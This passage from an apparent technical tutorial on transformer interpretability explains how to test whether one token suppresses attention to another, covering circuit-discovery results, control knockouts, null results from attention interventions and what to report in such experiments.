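where $p_j(t)$ is the weight source $j$ would have if all the scores were multiplied by $t$. The method, integrated gradients, averages the softmax's response along a path from equal weights to the actual ones. The sum is an average weighted by attention, so a neglected token counts for much less than in ACC.

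The search then removes the most important signals one by one, recomputing the row each time, until the weight on the chosen token falls below a threshold. Franco and colleagues set this threshold at 1.5 to 2.5 times the weight each token would have if attention were spread equally. In a 15-token sentence, the upper setting gives a threshold of 0.167. They remove a query signal by removing what the component wrote at the query position, but they remove a key signal from all the sources at once, because the other tokens' keys also affect the weight. Repeating the search for each head found upstream produces a circuit for a single text, with no comparison prompt.

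The resulting circuits are much smaller. For the task with Mary and John, the averages were:

| Model | Components, ACC | Components, ACC++ | Connections, ACC | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

The reduction is largest in Gemma-2 2B, where 97% of the connections disappear. The smaller circuits match circuits that researchers had found by other methods about as well as the old circuits did. Removing subsets of the signals also changed performance on this task substantially, while removing random signals changed it much less.

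### What removing a signal leaves open

A small circuit may be incomplete. If a head attends to a token only when two signals occur together, removing either one ends the attention, so the search stops and leaves out the other. The search also computes the importance scores only once, before removing anything, so it may not find the smallest possible set. The threshold is a rule of thumb, and changing it changes the size of the circuit.

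The criterion applies to one attention weight in one head, with the other inputs held fixed. It doesn't show that the model's answer depends on that weight, so the separate performance tests matter. The search also doesn't trace back through MLPs, so it can't show where an MLP's signal came from.

The main difficulty in finding suppression is that the search looks for causes of high attention. In the example, the head that lowers A's score by 1.10 gets an importance of −0.17 for the attention to A. The search removes the signals with the highest values, so it would not select this one even when tracing A. The same head gets +0.08 for the attention to B, because lowering A's score leaves more attention for B. To find what suppresses a token, a researcher therefore has to trace the tokens that gained the attention or look for signals with negative importance.

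Franco and colleagues' trace of GPT-2 small gives evidence on whether the S-inhibition heads lower one name's score or raise the other's. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads add a feature to "Kelly" that seems to mean "second item in a parallel pair". S-inhibition head 8.6 writes the same feature at the last word, "to". This match between query and key draws the attention of name mover 9.9 to "Kelly". If this is right, "Jack" loses at least some attention in such sentences through crowding out, because the score of "Kelly" rises.

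When the right name comes first, the name mover receives signals that point partly in the opposite direction, and the features that identify the right name are vaguer cues about sentence structure. Both results fit Merullo and colleagues' finding that the sign of one component determines which position the name mover avoids. They also suggest that the keys hold more relevant information than *Interpretability in the Wild* assumed.

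The evidence is only suggestive, because a language model wrote the feature descriptions, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that passed a statistical test. Patching head 8.6's output into the name mover's query and recording both names' scores before the softmax would show which score changed, without relying on those descriptions.

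## Controls and how to read the results together

Answer A's logit can rise after an edit even if B did not suppress A. Blocking attention to any source rescales the attention weights on the others, and almost any edit disturbs the model in ways that can raise or lower the logit by accident. Researchers check for these explanations with control edits, which resemble the main edit but should not affect the suspected suppression.

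### Four control edits

One can check for generic renormalization by blocking another source with the same attention weight as B. Suppose the example's row also contained an unrelated word C, and the exponentials were 1 for the opening token, 1 for A, 4 for B and 4 for C. Blocking either B or C then raises answer A's logit from 0.6 to 1.0. Now suppose B also subtracts 1 from answer A's logit per unit of attention, so the logit starts at 0.2. Blocking B raises it by 0.8 and blocking C by only 0.13, so most of the gain from blocking B can't be generic. The difference between the two gains doesn't measure B's message exactly, because blocking C gives B more attention, which strengthens that message.

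If the gains are equal, the knockout gives no evidence about B in particular, and the researcher still has to use a comparison text to show that B takes more attention than an ordinary word would. Equal gains are consistent with crowding out, since any token with a large attention weight has that effect.

The closest published version of this control matches heads rather than edges. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compares sets of 100 selected heads in Qwen3-VL-8B with random heads from the same layers, and then with random heads that also give the image a similar amount of attention. One selected set beat all 20 attention-matched draws but not all 20 layer-matched ones, so it's worth running both controls. More draws also allow a smaller p-value. The minimum is 1/21 (about 0.05) with 20 draws and 0.004 with the 250 draws used for two of the sets.

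The second control blocks a different kind of edge in the same layers, to check for general damage. If hiding the question or the punctuation from the query position helps answer A as much as hiding B does, the layers are probably just sensitive to being disturbed. Disturbance can also improve answers, as it did in *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest* (2026), which tests a method for reducing a vision-language model's errors about how objects relate to each other. Randomly changing the same number of image tokens also improved the answers a little.

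A different task can also serve as a control. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) selected five heads for their importance in a copying task. Their average effect on new copying examples was 0.412 nats (natural-log units), against 0.029 for random heads, and none of 1,000 random draws had as large an effect. But the same heads also had an effect of about 0.27 nats on arithmetic. The difference of 0.139 between the tasks was within the range for random heads, so some of the damage may have been unrelated to copying.

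The third control hides B from an unrelated query position, to test whether it matters which position reads B. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) uses this design to study how models link an object to a cultural identity. It blocks attention to the object from the identity associated with it and, as a control, from the other identity. The control position has to come after B in the text. An earlier position can't attend to B, so blocking that edge changes nothing and the control passes automatically.

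Finally, the researcher can repeat an edit with a value or a pattern from another natural text, to check whether the effect comes from activations that the model never normally forms. As with values, zero isn't always a neutral replacement for part of a key. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, removed attention sinks among image tokens by editing their keys along the direction of the text's sink. In Pixtral-12B, setting the component in that direction to zero only halved the sink's share of the attention to the image, from 0.49 to 0.25. When they made the same edit to random ordinary image tokens, those tokens became sinks and took a share of 0.56. Ordinary image keys in this model point away from the text's sink, so a key with a component of zero is closer to the sink's direction than they are. Setting the component to the median of the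 image keys instead removed the sink completely.

### Control edges in a model that picks options

Khan and colleagues ran the most thorough set of control edges. Their model, Laya, reads a text, a question and the options in one pass, and scores each option at a marker token placed in front of it. To make the names and descriptions conflict, they moved every name onto the next option's description. Their main fine-tuned version then chose the option with the right name but the wrong description in 66.9% of 320 questions. They call this the name shortcut.

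They set up ten knockout specifications, each of which states which tokens read, which tokens they read from, and whether the two belong to the same option. Each knockout covered every head in a window of four layers. The table shows eight of them. For the first two it gives the change in layers 14 to 17, and for the six controls the largest change in any window:

| Reading tokens | Hidden tokens | Change in the name shortcut, in points |
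|---|---|---|
| Marker | Its own option's name | −50.7 |
| Marker | Its own option's description | +19.3 |
| Marker | The text | −1.6 |
| Marker | The other options | +5.9 |
| Marker | The question | −2.8 |
| Name | Its description | +5.0 |
| Description | Its name | +2.5 |
| All tokens of an option | The other options | +5.6 |

Even the control with the largest effect changed the shortcut about a tenth as much as hiding the name did. General damage to these layers therefore can't explain the main result.

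The controls also give some evidence against generic renormalization. On average over heads and layers, the markers gave 24.9% of their attention to the question, 5.4% to their own option's name and 3.7% to its description. Hiding the question had almost no effect, even though it freed several times as much attention as hiding the name. But hiding the question raises the weights on the name and the description by the same factor, about a third, so the balance between them might not shift even if redistribution were important.

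The description's small attention weight is better evidence. Hiding the description frees less than 4% of the attention, which raises the name's weight by only about 4% of its original value, yet the shortcut rose by 19 points. So the description probably works against the name mainly through its own message. The averages could still hide a few heads that give the description most of their attention. Zeroing the description's values would directly test whether its message is responsible.

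A control can leave accuracy unchanged even when the hidden tokens matter. When Khan and colleagues hid the text from the markers in all 28 layers, accuracy with the original names stayed at 90.3%, although the model can't classify a text without using it. Information from the text must have reached the markers through other tokens.

Accuracy with the original names also stayed at 90.0% when they hid the names in layers 14 to 17. With the original names, both the name and the description point to the right answer and either is enough, so the unchanged accuracy doesn't show that the knockout did no harm. When they deleted the descriptions from all 951 questions in their full set, the same knockout cut accuracy from 83.8% to 61.5%.

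They also trained a version of Laya with shuffled names, which followed the name in only 11.2% of conflicts. When they hid the descriptions in layers 14 to 17, it followed the name in 55.9%. Evidently the model still read names after this training, but the descriptions outweighed them. One looks for this kind of recovery in a test of suppression, but the knockout alone can't show whether the descriptions outweigh the names through the information they pass on or by drawing attention away from the names.

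### When attention moves and the answer doesn't

Even a well-controlled shift of attention may have no effect on behaviour. Zhang and colleagues studied questions about small objects in large images. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four image tokens per picture received 66% of the attention to the image in the layer where their share was largest, regardless of the question. These sinks might draw attention away from the object the question is about.

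Spreading the sinks' attention over the other image tokens in every layer raised attention to the object by up to 2.6 times in Qwen3-VL-8B and by two to three times in InternVL3.5-8B, but accuracy stayed flat in both. This is good evidence that the sinks were not causing the models' errors on these questions. It is weaker evidence about competition within the image, because each remaining token received attention in proportion to what it already had, so irrelevant parts of the picture gained by the same factor as the object.

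When they instead edited the sinks' keys and let the softmax recompute, the text's own sink gained between 0.10 and 0.21 of the question's attention in four models, while the object gained none. Yet the most-attended image token was now on the object in 16% to 72% of the images, up from none before the edit. Someone looking only at the ranking of image tokens would wrongly conclude that the object had regained attention.

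Accuracy changed by at most three points in these models, probably because the sinks contribute so little to the attention output. They held 29% to 77% of the attention to the image in their strongest layer but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output's size. In Gemma-4, tokens with the same high attention have values of ordinary size and dominate the output of their layers, a difference that an attention map would not show.

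In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) displaced a source more completely. They took four heads in GPT-2 small that usually attend from a verb to its subject and forced them to attend only to a different noun, such as "window" in "The woman by the window is". They then compared the probability of "amused", which suits the woman, with that of "dusty", which suits the window. On a scale from 0 (the model treats the window as the subject) to 1 (it treats the woman as the subject), the average over their sentences fell from 0.94 to 0.72. The model still preferred the correct reading on average, even though the subject received no attention from the heads that seemed responsible for linking the verb to it.

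They also compared these four heads with random sets of four. The random heads had the larger effect in 12.3% of simulations by this measure, and in 3.5% by a second measure that covers all possible next words. Without that comparison, a researcher might have attributed the whole drop to the heads' special role. The other 140 heads could still attend to the subject, as could the tokens before the verb, so the result doesn't show that attention to subjects is unimportant.

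*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) reports a weaker null result. Dangal and Shakya added a constant to the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head, which raised attention to these tokens by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no reliable benefit. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances but got worse at long ones, and LLaMA-3.2-3B seemed to get worse, though only two runs support this. They confirmed the shift in attention only for tokens five positions back, so attention may hardly have moved at the longer distances.

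They also argue that how fast attention falls with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts. But in their clearest comparison, OPT-1.3B loses less attention with distance than LLaMA-3.2-1B and also retrieves better. At 80 tokens, it ranked the right name first in 84.0% of trials, against 58.5% for LLaMA-3.2-1B.

### Does attention mass track importance?

Attention weights are a poor guide to how much a single component matters. Two of the heads that Khan and colleagues ablated had almost the same effect on the name shortcut (3.8 and 3.7 logits), although the markers put 72% of their attention on their own option's name in one head and practically none in the other. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a model that uses attention to choose among the outputs of its own layers. In the inputs to the MLPs, the original token embedding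 had less than half the weight of the current layer's source, but removing the embedding did five times as much harm as removing that source.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, show that the weights do contain useful information if each head is weighted separately. Attention averaged over all heads predicted the effect of hiding a source well in some models and badly in others. When they learned one coefficient per head from examples of such knockouts, the weighted attention did about as well as running many knockouts on each new text. But they trained the coefficients to predict the total effect, so they don't separate the part due to the message from the part due to redistribution.

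A real loss of attention can also do more harm in some models than in others. When Mudarisov and colleagues surrounded one relevant fact with background text, the fact lost attention in all four models and the answers got worse. Each background token became less likely to outrank the fact, but there were so many more of them that the fact still fell in the ranking. The number of tokens needed to preserve the answers rose sharply in Gemma-7B without rescaling, but only weakly and irregularly in Qwen.

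### Six tests and four explanations

The example's numbers show what each test should find under each explanation. To keep the cases pure, B differs from a neutral word in one respect at most:

- Opposing message: B scores 0, like the neutral word, but lowers answer A's logit by 2 per unit of attention.
- Crowding out: B scores 1.39 and has no message for answer A.
- Score lowering: B scores 0 and triggers an earlier component that lowers A's score from 1.39 to 0.
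- No suppression: B scores 0 and does nothing to A beyond filling its place.

On the text with B, the exponentials are 5, 1 and 4 under crowding out and 5, 1 and 1 in the other three cases. The knockout, the value zeroing and the pattern patch all apply to this one head. The ablations remove the upstream component that gives B its opposing value, raises B's score or lowers A's. The first five columns give the change in answer A's logit. The last column gives the change in A's log-odds against the opening token when B replaces the neutral word. A dagger marks a result that at least one other explanation also predicts. This comparison counts only whether the value rises, falls or stays the same, because nobody knows the sizes in advance in a real model.

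| Explanation | Knockout of B | Value zeroing of B | Pattern patch | Frozen ablation | Recomputed ablation | Log-odds check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing message | +0.429 † | +0.286 | 0 † | +0.286 | +0.286 † | 0 † |
| Crowding out | +0.4 † | 0 † | +0.257 † | 0 † | +0.257 † | 0 † |
| Score lowering | +0.143 † | 0 † | +1.543 † | 0 † | +1.543 † | −1.39 |
| No suppression | +0.143 † | 0 † | 0 † | 0 † | 0 | 0 † |

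The knockout column is the least informative. Blocking B always rescales A's weight, so answer A's logit rises from 0.857 to 1.0 even when B suppresses nothing, and the figure is exactly the same when B lowers A's score. Value zeroing and the frozen ablation respond only to an opposing message. The pattern patch responds only to a changed score, and the log-odds change only under score lowering. The recomputed ablation detects all three kinds of suppression but does not distinguish them.

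Every cell for crowding out has a dagger, so no single test can establish it. The best evidence is that a pattern patch raises answer A's logit and the log-odds don't change. The raw scores are still needed to rule out that B lowered the scores of A and the opening token by the same amount.

In practice, a competing token will often have several of these effects at once, and later heads may compensate for them, so a result may not match any single row.

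### Which test to run first

The log-odds check takes the least compute, because two ordinary runs, one on each text, cover every head at once. The same runs supply the stored patterns for later patches. Value zeroing and knockout each take one further run per edit, and a pattern patch takes one run for each set of heads, or two with the reverse direction. The frozen and recomputed ablations should come last, because they take two runs per component and the researcher usually doesn't know which component to remove. If patching the patterns of all the suspected heads together leaves A's contribution unchanged, there is little point in searching for what shaped those patterns.

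Controls can take more compute than the main test. Khan and colleagues moved eight kinds of knockout through 13 windows of layers, which takes 104 runs per question. It therefore makes sense to narrow down the layers first and run the full set of controls only on those layers.

For a large collection of texts, the weighted attention of Cohen-Wang and colleagues can help choose which sources to test. Learning the coefficients took them the equivalent of about 64,000 runs, and each new text then took less than half a run. The alternative takes at least 32 knockouts per text, so learning the coefficients saves compute overall after about 2,000 texts.

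### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to tell which row of the table a result fits:

- The attention weights on A, B and any sinks before and after each edit, for each edited head. The measurement should be at the positions and distances where the behaviour matters, which is what Dangal and Shakya's check lacked.
- Where the freed attention went. "The competitor lost attention" and "the displaced source gained it" are separate findings, and in Zhang and colleagues' key edits only the first was true.
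- Answer A's own logit, alongside the difference between the two answers and A's contribution at the edited head.
- The heads and layers edited, how the researcher chose them, and what happened in neighbouring layers. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) warns that the effect of a knockout depends on the chosen prompt and window of layers, and that a few diagnostic cases can't establish a general mechanism.
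- The variation over prompts. Huynh and colleagues resampled their questions 10,000 times to get a 95% interval for each knockout. They also reported which questions two knockouts both repaired, which two similar averages would not reveal.
- Null results, with the smallest effect that the test could have detected. An interval that runs from a small loss to a large gain doesn't show that B has no effect.

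Writing down predictions before the experiment makes null results more informative. Khan and colleagues wrote down 12 and reported that 9 failed. For example, they expected ten heads to account for at least half of the name shortcut's summed effect over all heads, but the top ten accounted for 29%. If they had reported only the knockouts that worked, readers might have pictured a small circuit that the model doesn't have.
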